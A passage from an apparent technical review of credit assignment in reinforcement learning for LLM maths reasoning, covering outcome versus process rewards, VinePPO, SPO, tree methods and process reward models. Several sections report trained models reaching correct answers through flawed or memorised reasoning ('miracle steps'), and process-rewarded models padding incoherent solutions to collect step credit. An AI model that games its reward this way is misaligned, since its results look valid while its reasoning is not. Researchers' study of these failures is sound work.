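The two measures gave opposite results when comparing Qwen2.5-32B with its version trained with DAPO, the refined variant of GRPO. By Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one and even overtook it as the number of attempts grew. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better evidence because it appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The difference was small on the easier MATH-500, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

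Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. This share rose from the first steps on both easy and hard training problems. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. The reward could no longer improve that reasoning much because nearly all solutions to these problems already scored the same.

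Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest caution about what outcome training improves. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that it made solutions to GSM8K problems more coherent from step to step, which the paper distinguishes from making them valid. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes which outputs a model favours, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

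### Unsupported leaps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base using PPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, then sorted the flawed solutions that had earned it by type of flaw. Some generalised from a few cases, and some relied on coincidence, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Others contained what the researchers call miracle steps, where a confused derivation suddenly continues with the correct result.

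Memory is a likely source of these leaps. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solutions. Many of the answers were too varied to guess blindly. The evidence is a correlation, though, and they do not rule out that some of the problems with miracle steps were easier to approximate.

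For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward from a second network, which scored each solution from 0 to 10 against a list of criteria written for that problem. On AIME 2024, the chance of at least one solution with a right answer and sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with outcome reward to 62.6% with the criteria. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while slips that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and judged the results. A check against human grades showed no bias towards the new model, but the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the criteria from the benefit of learning from a stronger model.

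A valid derivation may also contribute nothing to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after each token and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from its probability after the full reasoning. If the probability hardly differs at any point, the model had settled on the answer before it began to reason. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to recover it, with and without the question. If the other model gives the same answer both times, the reasoning is sufficient by itself.

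Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the final answer. The model's answers came to depend less on its written reasoning in 19 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient for reaching the answer in 17. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so it apparently did not need written reasoning for those tasks. Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Adding the two measures to the reward raised both without lowering accuracy.

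These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things:

| Study | Comparison | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | None | A right answer in which human experts accept every step |
| Wen and colleagues | Before and after outcome training | At least one right and sound solution in K attempts |
| Mang and colleagues | Outcome reward and scored criteria | At least one right and sound solution in K attempts |
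| Yu and colleagues | Before and after outcome training | An answer that depends on the reasoning, and reasoning that suffices to find it |

Outcome reward can improve a model's reasoning and still leave it less sound than a reward for reasoning would. A model can also have a high CoT-Pass@K while producing many flawed solutions, since one sound solution among 1,024 is enough. Someone who reads a single answer needs to know how often right answers are soundly derived, and even Wen and colleagues' results on this are mixed.

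### Adding the reasoning to the reward

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied the share of process reward directly. They trained a model of 107 million parameters from scratch on synthetic stories in which people give, lend, break and repair objects. In deductive tasks, the model follows the events forward to say, for instance, who ends up with an object. In abductive tasks, it works backwards to find a missing event or starting fact. Training with GRPO then used the reward

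$$R = w\,P + (1-w) \ \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad R = 0 \ \text{ if it is wrong},$$

where $P$ is 1 if the whole chain of reasoning matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

With a pure outcome reward ($w = 0$), performance on abductive tasks fell below that of the model before GRPO for both training data mixtures tested. Raising $w$ to 0.2 was enough to restore it, while deductive performance was best at $w = 0.8$. The performance score requires both the right answer and matching reasoning, so the drop may not mean fewer right answers. The researchers ran each setting only once.

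GRPO's scaling may explain why a 20% weight is enough. If every solution in a group has the right answer, pure outcome reward gives them all an advantage of zero. With $w = 0.2$, solutions with matching reasoning get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.8. If half the group matches, the scaling turns this 0.2 difference into advantages of +1 and −1.

Process reward can also make the reasoning worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward is the share of a solution's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that are much too long. They measured accuracy on the full test set and the validity of the reasoning on 45 questions:

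| Process share of the reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 56% |
| 0% | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% | 49.3% | – |
| 50% | 57.4% | – |
| 90% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 100% | 63.7% | 22% |

Pure process reward gave the highest accuracy, ten points above pure outcome reward, but the fewest valid solutions. The paper's abstract says the opposite about validity, but its error analysis is consistent with the low figure: models trained with pure process reward wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. A solution can earn reward for each matching calculation even if its reasoning is incoherent as a whole. With 45 questions, the difference between 22% and 40% validity could be due to chance, but the fall from 56% before training is too large for that. The accuracy gains over the untrained model are inflated, because that model had to answer without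 written reasoning.

Despite their name, the process rewards in both experiments give the policy only one number per solution, as do the criteria of Mang and colleagues. The improvements therefore come from scoring something more informative than the final answer, not from penalizing the faulty step specifically.

### When every attempt fails

Unlike a check of the final answer, a reward for partial progress can also distinguish between failures. When only the final answer is rewarded, every advantage is zero in a group where all attempts fail, so only the drift penalty still acts on the policy. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it learns nothing from 85% of groups of 16. PPO's advantages on failed attempts are also zero once its critic has learned to predict zero, and DPO has no correct solution to put in a pair.

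Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether more precise credit helps on a search problem. The model sees a list of links that form a star, with ten arms of ten points each, and has to give the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded before training, and its success rate was still zero after training with a version of GRPO.

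VinePPO, which estimates the value of each step from fresh rollouts instead of a critic, also stayed at zero, even with more rollouts and about five times as much training. The rollouts from every intermediate step failed, so the estimated chance of success was 0 before and after each step, which made the advantage 0 as well. A method that rewards the model for producing at least one success in several attempts also failed, because it made training unstable. On a star with three arms of three points, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, all the methods worked, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than GRPO.

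Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models finish the partial solutions. These models solved about 65% and 85% of the hard problems and produced non-zero advantages for 50% to 60% of the steps. The policy still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models differed too much from the policy. A step from which a stronger model can succeed may be of no use to a policy that cannot continue in the same way. They did not test grading each step's correctness independently of whether any model can finish the solution.

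When half the training problems were easier stars with five arms of five points, the model learned the hard task from outcome reward alone, without any change to the algorithm, and reached about 85%. This agrees with the results of Ran-Milo and colleagues on easier training problems, but not every kind of easy problem helped. When the easier stars had two arms of five points, the model learned to explore only two arms before answering. When they had five arms of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of links and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the training set but kept failing on the hard half.

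## Can restarting a solution from the middle locate the error?

A half-finished solution is only text, so a language model can continue it from any point. To estimate how well the solution is going, one can let the model finish it several times from that point and count the right answers. This directly measures what PPO's critic is trained to predict. The "vine" variant of an older algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, used such restarts in 2015, but few reinforcement learning environments allowed them. Kazemnejad and colleagues applied the idea to language models in VinePPO, which replaces PPO's critic with these restarts.

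### How VinePPO scores a step

The policy writes a solution as usual, and VinePPO then splits it into steps. On GSM8K, each line is a step. On MATH, a step ends at a line break or punctuation mark, but never inside a formula. VinePPO tries to divide pieces longer than 100 characters further, for instance at an equals sign.

At each boundary $s$, the policy writes $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$. Their average reward is the estimated value:

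$$\hat V(s) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k).$$

A step that leads from boundary $s$ to boundary $s'$ then gets the advantage

$$\hat A = r + \hat V(s') - \hat V(s),$$

and so does every token in it. For all steps but the last, $r$ is zero. For the last step, $r$ is the final reward and $\hat V(s')$ is zero. PPO's clipped update does the rest. VinePPO uses the continuations only to measure values and does not train on them.

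The resulting update is correct on average for any $K$, even $K = 1$. Giving all tokens of a step the same advantage does not change this, because VinePPO subtracts the value at a point before the step's first token. But the shared advantage gives a wrong digit the same penalty as the harmless words around it in that step.

In the survey of credit assignment, Zhang gives a different formula for VinePPO: the final reward minus the value before the token. This formula is also right on average, but it would assign −0.5 to the good plan in step 2 of the failed average-speed solution, as PPO does with $\lambda = 1$. With the formula in the original paper, a later mistake in the same solution does not count against the plan.

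### The average-speed problem with nine rollouts

VinePPO's default is $K = 9$. The counts below are invented but typical for the chances of success in the failed average-speed solution.

| Step | Right answers before | Right answers after | Estimated advantage | True advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the data | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 2. Chooses the plan | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 | +0.33 | +0.3 | 0.21 |
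| 3. 30/15 = 3 hours (the mistake) | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | −0.67 | −0.7 | 0.17 |
| 4. 150 km and 5 hours | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5. 150/5 = 30 km/h | 0 of 9 | final reward 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.10 |

A single failed solution is enough to find the mistake and reward the plan. The standard error of one value estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}},$$

which is 0.17 for a true value of 0.5. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is usually larger. The mistake in step 3 stands out clearly, at about four standard errors. The plan in step 2 is less safe, and about one time in twenty, nine rollouts per boundary would give it a negative advantage. Steps 1 and 4 get small penalties by chance, which average out over many solutions.

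Kazemnejad and colleagues found that 70–90% of VinePPO's value estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, compared with at most about 65% of the critic's. None of these accurate VinePPO estimates can be for states with an even chance of success, because the possible estimates closest to 0.5 are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both off by 0.056. Most states in real solutions must therefore have values close to 0 or 1, where even a few rollouts give the same result. This also explains why VinePPO's errors, unlike the critic's, shrank towards the end of a solution.

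### Slower updates, faster training

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on DeepSeekMath 7B and on RhoMath 1.1B, a smaller open mathematics model. They fine-tuned each model on worked solutions from GSM8K or MATH and then trained it with each method on 64 of its own solutions per problem. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both models and both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and DPO-Positive. Its lead over PPO was wider on MATH, the harder dataset. The timings on MATH were:

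| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per update, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per update, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in updates needed to match PPO's peak | 9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Reduction in time needed to match PPO's peak | 3.0-fold | 1.51-fold |

VinePPO's updates took up to five times as long on the small model and twice as long on the large one, but each update improved the model more. The 3.0-fold time saving for the small model is less certain, because the average times per update imply a saving closer to 1.9-fold.

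VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. This is useful because hard problems with checkable answers are scarce. VinePPO may generalize better because it leaves out steps with zero advantage, so it changes the model less at steps that did not affect the estimated chance of a correct answer. It was also more accurate than PPO at the same distance from the reference model.

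Test accuracy on RhoMath rose as the number of rollouts, $K$, went from 1 to 3 to 9. With $K = 1$, every value estimate is either 0 or 1, yet training still worked. More rollouts made each update slower but reduced the total time to a given accuracy.

The comparison with PPO isolates the effect of better values less cleanly than Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest. Their PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the formula for the advantage changed along with the source of the values. The critic also lacked the fixes that VC-PPO later introduced, so it is unclear whether rollouts would outperform a well-trained critic.

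### Re-feeding text adds noise

Restarting from text restores the model's state only approximately. While a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Feeding the text in again recomputes those results in differently arranged batches, and rounding makes the probabilities slightly different.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how restarting from re-fed text instead of the stored state affects results on GSM8K problems. At points where the model's two most likely tokens were close, Matteson continued the solution from each token and compared the success rates. This comparison was run twice from the stored state and once from re-fed text, with the same random numbers each time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four continuations per token, the two runs from the stored state disagreed on whether the difference was positive,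 negative or zero in 15% of the cases where any run found a difference. With re-fed text, the disagreement rose to 34%. Across six set-ups, re-feeding raised the disagreement rate by 14 to 28 percentage points. Software that always adds numbers in the same order removed every disagreement. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) traces such differences to the cache by transplanting it between runs.

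Most of the changes were small or zero, and their average was indistinguishable from zero. They should therefore have little effect on VinePPO, which averages over many steps and already draws its continuations at random. The noise matters more for methods that pick out individual "critical" tokens. When Matteson selected tokens with a large effect on the outcome, the selections from the two stored-state runs had 84% of their combined tokens in common. With re-fed text, the overlap was only 68%.

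### Segments instead of steps

A much bigger problem for VinePPO is the compute needed for long solutions. It grows roughly with the square of the length, because a longer solution has more boundaries and more text left to write after each one. With steps of 50 tokens and nine rollouts per boundary, a solution of 500 tokens needs about 25,000 extra tokens, and one of 10,000 tokens needs about 9 million. Kazemnejad and colleagues generated up to 30,000 tokens per second on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, the rollouts for a single batch of 512 solutions of 10,000 tokens would take about 43 hours.

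In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider VinePPO impractical for long reasoning. Their method, SPO, restarts less often, at the ends of segments that need not be complete thoughts. For short solutions, it sets the boundaries so that each segment normally contains five cutpoints, which are tokens that had a low probability when the model wrote them. Where every token is nearly certain, the model would almost always write the same text, so the chance of success can hardly change. Only the cutpoints receive the segment's advantage.

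RhoMath 1.1B reached the following accuracies on GSM8K:

| Method | Tokens updated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | All | 45.7% |
| GRPO | Cutpoints only | 53.6% |
| SPO | All | 55.0% |
| SPO | Cutpoints only | 56.7% |

SPO was also more accurate than VinePPO and took less time to generate text. But ignoring nearly certain tokens closed about 70% of GRPO's gap to SPO without any restarts. Guo and colleagues suspect that updating those tokens encourages overfitting. When both methods update only cutpoints, estimating the advantage of each segment raises accuracy by 3 points.

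Very fine-grained credit did not seem necessary. Segments with two cutpoints worked slightly better than segments with five, but segments with 100 did much worse.

### Trees of solutions

VinePPO and the short-solution version of SPO discard their rollouts after counting the right answers. For long solutions, Guo and colleagues arrange the rollouts in a tree so that they can train on them too. The model writes six openings, six continuations of each opening, and six endings for each continuation, which makes 216 complete solutions with shared beginnings. The value of a segment is the average value of its continuations, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of the alternatives written from the same point.

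The tree's shape limits how precisely it can locate an error. In the version for GSM8K, the first two segments are 30 tokens each, and the third runs to the end of the solution. A mistake at token 150 therefore counts against every token from 61 on.

The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, with a limit of at most 4,000 tokens. On MATH-500, its accuracy depended heavily on how much it was allowed to write in the test:

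| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO's lead over GRPO shrinks from almost 12 points to less than 1 when the token limit is high. Training with the tree mainly taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens. The SPO model solved hardly any problems that the GRPO model could not solve with a higher limit. Guo and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to more precise credit assignment.

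Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, avoid extra rollouts altogether. Their method, TEMPO, takes an ordinary GRPO group and merges solutions for as long as their tokens are identical. The value of a shared beginning is the average reward of all solutions that contain it. For solution $i$, each token's advantage is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{\big(R_i - \bar R\big) + \big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

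where $\bar R$ is the average reward of the group. The second bracket is zero except where solutions diverge. Summed over a solution, it equals $R_i - \bar R$, because the values in between cancel. TEMPO thus gives every token GRPO's advantage and then distributes the same amount once more among the branching points.

TEMPO can locate an error very well or very badly, depending on where the solutions in a group diverge. Suppose a group has two solutions to the average-speed problem that are identical until step 3, where one writes the right digit and the other the wrong one. The value drops from 0.5 to 0 at the wrong digit, so that digit gets −2 while the other tokens of the failed solution get −1. If the solutions differ from the first word instead, the failed solution's first word gets −2 and the wrong digit gets −1. The group provides no further information about where a solution went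 wrong once it has separated from all the others.

TEMPO still outscored GRPO on MATH, by 87.0% to 82.4% with Qwen3-1.7B and by 91.0% to 87.6% with Qwen3-4B. Tran and colleagues also report gains of about 3 points on medical exam questions. These scores do not show whether the solutions diverged at the decisive steps.

### Branching where the model is unsure

Deliberate branching avoids relying on chance overlaps, but it requires choosing where to branch. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) describes this choice as an unresolved question. Many methods branch where the policy is uncertain about the next token, because restarts from a point with only one likely continuation would all look the same.

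Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization*, point out that a model may be uncertain about a choice that does not affect the answer, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore". For this reason, they use uncertainty only to choose where to restart, and rewards to decide how much the choice mattered. Their method, CBPO, allows 16 rollouts per problem. It writes six complete solutions, checks the policy's uncertainty every 64 tokens, and then uses up to ten rollouts for branches, with limits that stop the branches from clustering in one place.

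When a group of branches shares an opening, that opening gets the average of their GRPO advantages. Suppose a failed solution to the average-speed problem has an advantage of −1, and three restarts from just before the mistake succeed, with +1 each. The shared opening, including the good plan, gets +0.5. Each continuation keeps its own advantage, which CBPO increases if the rewards in its group varied more than usual and reduces if they varied less. At the settings used, this changes the advantage by at most 10%.

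Wang and colleagues trained models that could search the web and run Python. On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 66.0% with CBPO and 62.1% with GRPO. Removing the adjustment for varying rewards lowered CBPO's average to 63.0%, which seems a large effect for an adjustment of at most 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from four problems on two AIME exams, which have only 30 problems each but count as much in the average as the larger tests. The evidence for the adjustment is therefore weak, although Qwen3-4B showed a similar drop.

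One failed solution shows why it matters where a restart begins. The model listed only six of the possible ways to put brackets in an arithmetic expression, then ran a program that correctly evaluated this incomplete list. Some methods restart only after a tool has returned its output, which would have been too late here because the model had already made the error.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) describes another way to choose where to branch. Its method, TriGRPO, stores actions from earlier trajectories and branches when the model reaches a matching state but is about to act differently. One branch takes the stored action and the other takes the model's own, and the difference between their rewards is −1, 0 or 1.

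### Substitutes without rollouts

GRPO-λ, the variant of GRPO that weights tokens by their position, needs no restarts at all. Parthasarathi and colleagues start from the sum in generalised advantage estimation but replace every one-step error with the GRPO advantage $A$ of the whole solution. At the start of an update, a token with $m$ tokens left, counting itself, then has the coefficient

$$A\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{m-1}) = A\,\frac{1-\lambda^m}{1-\lambda}.$$

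With $\lambda = 0.99$, the last token has a weight of 1 and a token 500 places from the end has a weight of about 99.

A second version, whose weights grow towards the end of the solution instead of the beginning, did about equally well on average. Because opposite weightings helped about equally, the improvement probably doesn't come from locating errors better. The researchers also clipped negative advantages at −0.1 to keep training stable, so failed solutions had little influence. The policy still drifted further from the reference model than under GRPO.

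Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do take the content of a step into account. After each step, they measure how probable the model finds the known correct answer $a^*$:

$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\log \pi(a^* \mid x, \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } k).$$

A step earns credit only if it raises this figure above its previous maximum:

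$$\Delta_k = \max\big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\big).$$

This requires the model to score the answer after each step but not to write continuations. Li and colleagues found that only 4% of the steps in the solutions they analysed raised the probability of the answer by more than 0.5.

They use the measure to shorten solutions by penalizing any that are longer than the median correct solution in their group. Most of the penalty falls on the steps that contributed least. Across six tests in mathematics, science and coding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote 56% less on average, and its accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%.

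The method is not designed to find mistakes. It applies the step credit only to solutions with correct answers, because the researchers expected noisy step scores to disrupt learning from incorrect ones. $\Delta_k$ also cannot be negative, so a false step and a harmless repetition both get zero.

### A step's value is not its correctness

Even with unlimited rollouts, a value would only measure how likely this policy is to reach the right answer. That is the quantity to use for raising the success rate, but it does not show whether a step is correct.

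The estimated chance of success sometimes drops at the step where the error occurs. In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the model is told that $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$ and has to find $g(4)$. It starts to calculate $f(x)$ for $x = 4$, when it should look for the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ equal to 4. The estimate falls by 0.6 at that step, and the model never recovers.

In another example, the model has to write $\frac{4+3c}{7}+2$ as a single fraction. It correctly rewrites the second term as $\frac{14}{7}$, and the estimate falls by 0.3. It then correctly adds the fractions, and the estimate rises by 0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe these steps as neither meaningfully wrong nor insightful. With nine rollouts, some of the movement could be sampling error. But a correct step can also lower the true value, for instance if it leads to a calculation the policy often gets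 wrong.

The gap is widest when a model corrects its own errors or guesses the right answer. If a policy always noticed the wrong division in the average-speed problem and corrected it later, the mistake would have an advantage of zero, so training would not discourage it. A model that decides to average the two speeds will almost certainly get 37.5 km/h, which is the correct answer. Because that decision raises its chance of success from 0.5 to nearly 1, VinePPO gives the invalid method an advantage of almost +0.5, compared with +0.3 for the sound plan. More rollouts would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the invalid method's advantage.

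A step's value also changes as the policy learns, although its correctness does not. Setting up an equation may lower a model's chance of success early in training, when it often makes algebra mistakes, and raise it later. VinePPO therefore has to measure values again for each new batch. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked only final answers, so VinePPO's higher test accuracy does not show that it made the reasoning sounder. Developers who use rollouts to label training data for process reward models face the same problem, because a lucky shortcut can count as a good step.

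## How are models that grade single steps built, and how well do they find errors?

A process reward model (PRM) can score every step of a solution in a single reading, with no restarts. It is usually a language model that developers have retrained to output, after each step, a probability $p_t$ that the step is right. With labels $z_t$, 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \big[z_t \log p_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

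PRMs differ mainly in where the labels come from. People can supply them, but so can rollouts, final answers or another language model.

Researchers test PRMs in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM picks the one it rates highest, and the researchers check whether its final answer is correct. In error location, the PRM must identify the first wrong step in a given solution. A PRM can select well just by recognising plausible answers, so a good selection score does not show that it can find mistakes.

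### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people grade a GPT-4-based model's solutions to MATH problems. The graders marked each step positive, neutral or negative and, in nearly all of the data, stopped at the first negative step. In the failed average-speed solution, they would have accepted steps 1 and 2, rejected step 3 (30/15 = 3), and left steps 4 and 5 unmarked. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

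Because human labels are expensive, the researchers mostly showed the labelers solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

For the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying together its estimates of the probability that each step was correct. The top-scoring solution was right for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat both the most common answer and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 problems from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the reward model trained on final answers 63.8%, and the most common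 answer 61.3%.

The outcome-trained reward model saw about ten times as many solutions as the step-trained one, and its solutions were drawn at random. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions, with the large PRM in place of human graders. They used three kinds of labels: a PRM verdict on each step, one verdict per solution that was positive only if the PRM accepted every step, and a check of the final answer. Models trained on step verdicts selected solutions best at every data size, and those trained on the PRM's whole-solution verdicts beat those trained on final-answer checks.

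It is debatable which of the two outcome labels is the right baseline. Lightman and colleagues prefer the PRM's whole-solution labels because they think MATH may exaggerate the problem of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, but they leave the choice to readers. The final-answer check is closer to what developers use in reinforcement learning. The PRM's labels isolate the benefit of knowing where the error is, since they already remove much of the harm from lucky answers.

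The PRM still missed subtle errors. In a problem about exchanging coloured balls, it accepted a count of 5 favourable outcomes when there were 10.

### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human graders with a second model, the completer, which continues a solution several times from the end of each step. Under their hard rule, a step is good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Under the soft rule, its label is the share of continuations that do. The nine continuations per step assumed earlier for the average-speed problem would give these labels:

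| Step | Human label | Right continuations | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the data | Good | 4 of 9 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 2. Chooses the plan | Good | 7 of 9 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3. 30/15 = 3 hours (the mistake) | Bad | 1 of 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 4. 150 km and 5 hours | None | 0 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. 150/5 = 30 km/h | None | Final answer wrong | 0 | 0 |

The hard rule labels the mistake "good" because one continuation recovered from it, and then labels the correct addition in step 4 "bad". If each continuation has a 0.1 chance of recovering, at least one of eight succeeds 57% of the time, and more continuations make a false "good" more likely. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. Hard labels based on four continuations were right 86% of the time, but with more continuations they became less accurate, while soft labels moved closer to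 the human ones. PRMs trained on either kind selected solutions about equally well, and the researchers used hard labels for convenience.

They then used the PRM in PPO, with a reward at the end of each step. Mistral-7B, an open model that they had fine-tuned on worked solutions, reached these accuracies:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| PPO with an outcome-trained reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
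| PPO with step rewards | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The outcome baseline was a learned reward model, so the experiment does not show that step rewards beat a direct check of the answer. The PRM also became less useful for selecting answers as the policy improved. Before PPO, selecting answers with the PRM scored 37.3% on MATH-500, compared with 35.1% for choosing the most common answer. After PPO, the PRM method scored 41.1%, below the 42.3% for choosing the most common answer.

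Continuing from every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces it with a binary search. The method, OmegaPRM, continues a solution that has a wrong answer from near its middle. The search moves to the second half if any continuation reaches the correct answer, and to the first half otherwise. With $k$ continuations per test, a solution of $M$ steps takes about $k \log_2 M$ continuations instead of $kM$.

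In the average-speed problem, the search could begin by sampling eight continuations after step 3. If all eight fail, it samples eight more after step 2, where some almost certainly succeed, and correctly marks step 3 as the error. That takes 16 continuations, compared with 32 for testing after each of the first four steps. But all eight fail only 43% of the time. Otherwise the search moves on to steps 4 and 5 and never returns to step 3. With the assumed chances of success, it marks step 4 as the error in about 25% of all searches and step 5 in about 32%.

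OmegaPRM stores its continuations in a tree and searches them for further errors. It first searches failed continuations from points where the model usually succeeds, because those contain avoidable mistakes. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, 75 times the 200,000 produced by testing every step. Luo and colleagues divide solutions into about 16 pieces, so binary search alone would reduce the computation only about fourfold. Most of the gain presumably comes from reusing continuations.

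Luo and colleagues raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from sampling 64 solutions and taking the most common answer, which gave 67.2%. Weighting the votes by their PRM's scores added 2.2 points, whereas weighting them with a PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4. On a small test of single steps, their PRM classified 70.1% correctly when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard labels.

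### Labels from final answers alone

A reward model can also learn step scores without any step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained one to predict only whether the final answer is right, but gave it the form of DPO's implicit reward. The score of a partial solution is then

$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}|x)},$$

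and the score of a step is the change in $q_t$. This carries over the token-level reading of DPO to other losses, including one that needs no preference pairs. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM and prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y_{\le t}\big],$$

where $r(y)$ is the model's score for a complete solution. In words, the score of a partial solution is a kind of average over the ways the reference model might finish it, with more weight on continuations that score well.

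The proof guarantees that the partial scores are consistent with the model's own whole-solution scores, but not that either kind of score is right. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any two language models that can write the same texts, even untrained ones.

Collecting data and training the implicit PRM took about one thirty-ninth as much computation as for Math-Shepherd. Averaged over three solution-writing models and several values of N, the DPO version of the implicit PRM selected a correct solution on MATH-500 50.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the researchers' own version of Math-Shepherd. Selecting by the starting model's plain log-probabilities already gave 45.8%. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, though Yuan and colleagues warn that those labels are noisy. Training lowered the best grader's own accuracy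 at solving MATH-500 problems from 45.2% to 25.8%.

The implicit PRM adds up the scores of all steps, so a few good steps can compensate for a fatal one. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start instead from the idea that a solution is only as strong as its weakest step. In their method, Learnable Credit Assignment (LCA), the grader outputs a probability $e_t$ that the solution contains an error by step $t$. A weighted average then gives the probability that the whole solution is wrong:

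$$\hat e = \sum_t w_t\, e_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(e_t/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\alpha)}.$$

Training compares $\hat e$ with the result of checking the final answer. A small $\alpha$ puts nearly all the weight on the points most likely to be wrong, while a large one weights all points nearly equally. Suppose the grader gives the five steps of the average-speed solution error probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95. Then $\hat e$ is 0.91 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.73 for $\alpha = 1$, compared with 0.58 for a plain average.

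Taking the maximum failed in early experiments, although it follows the weakest-link idea most literally. The last step alone determines whether the solution contains an error, so the grader learned to give meaningful scores only there. The weighted average avoids this by giving every step some influence.

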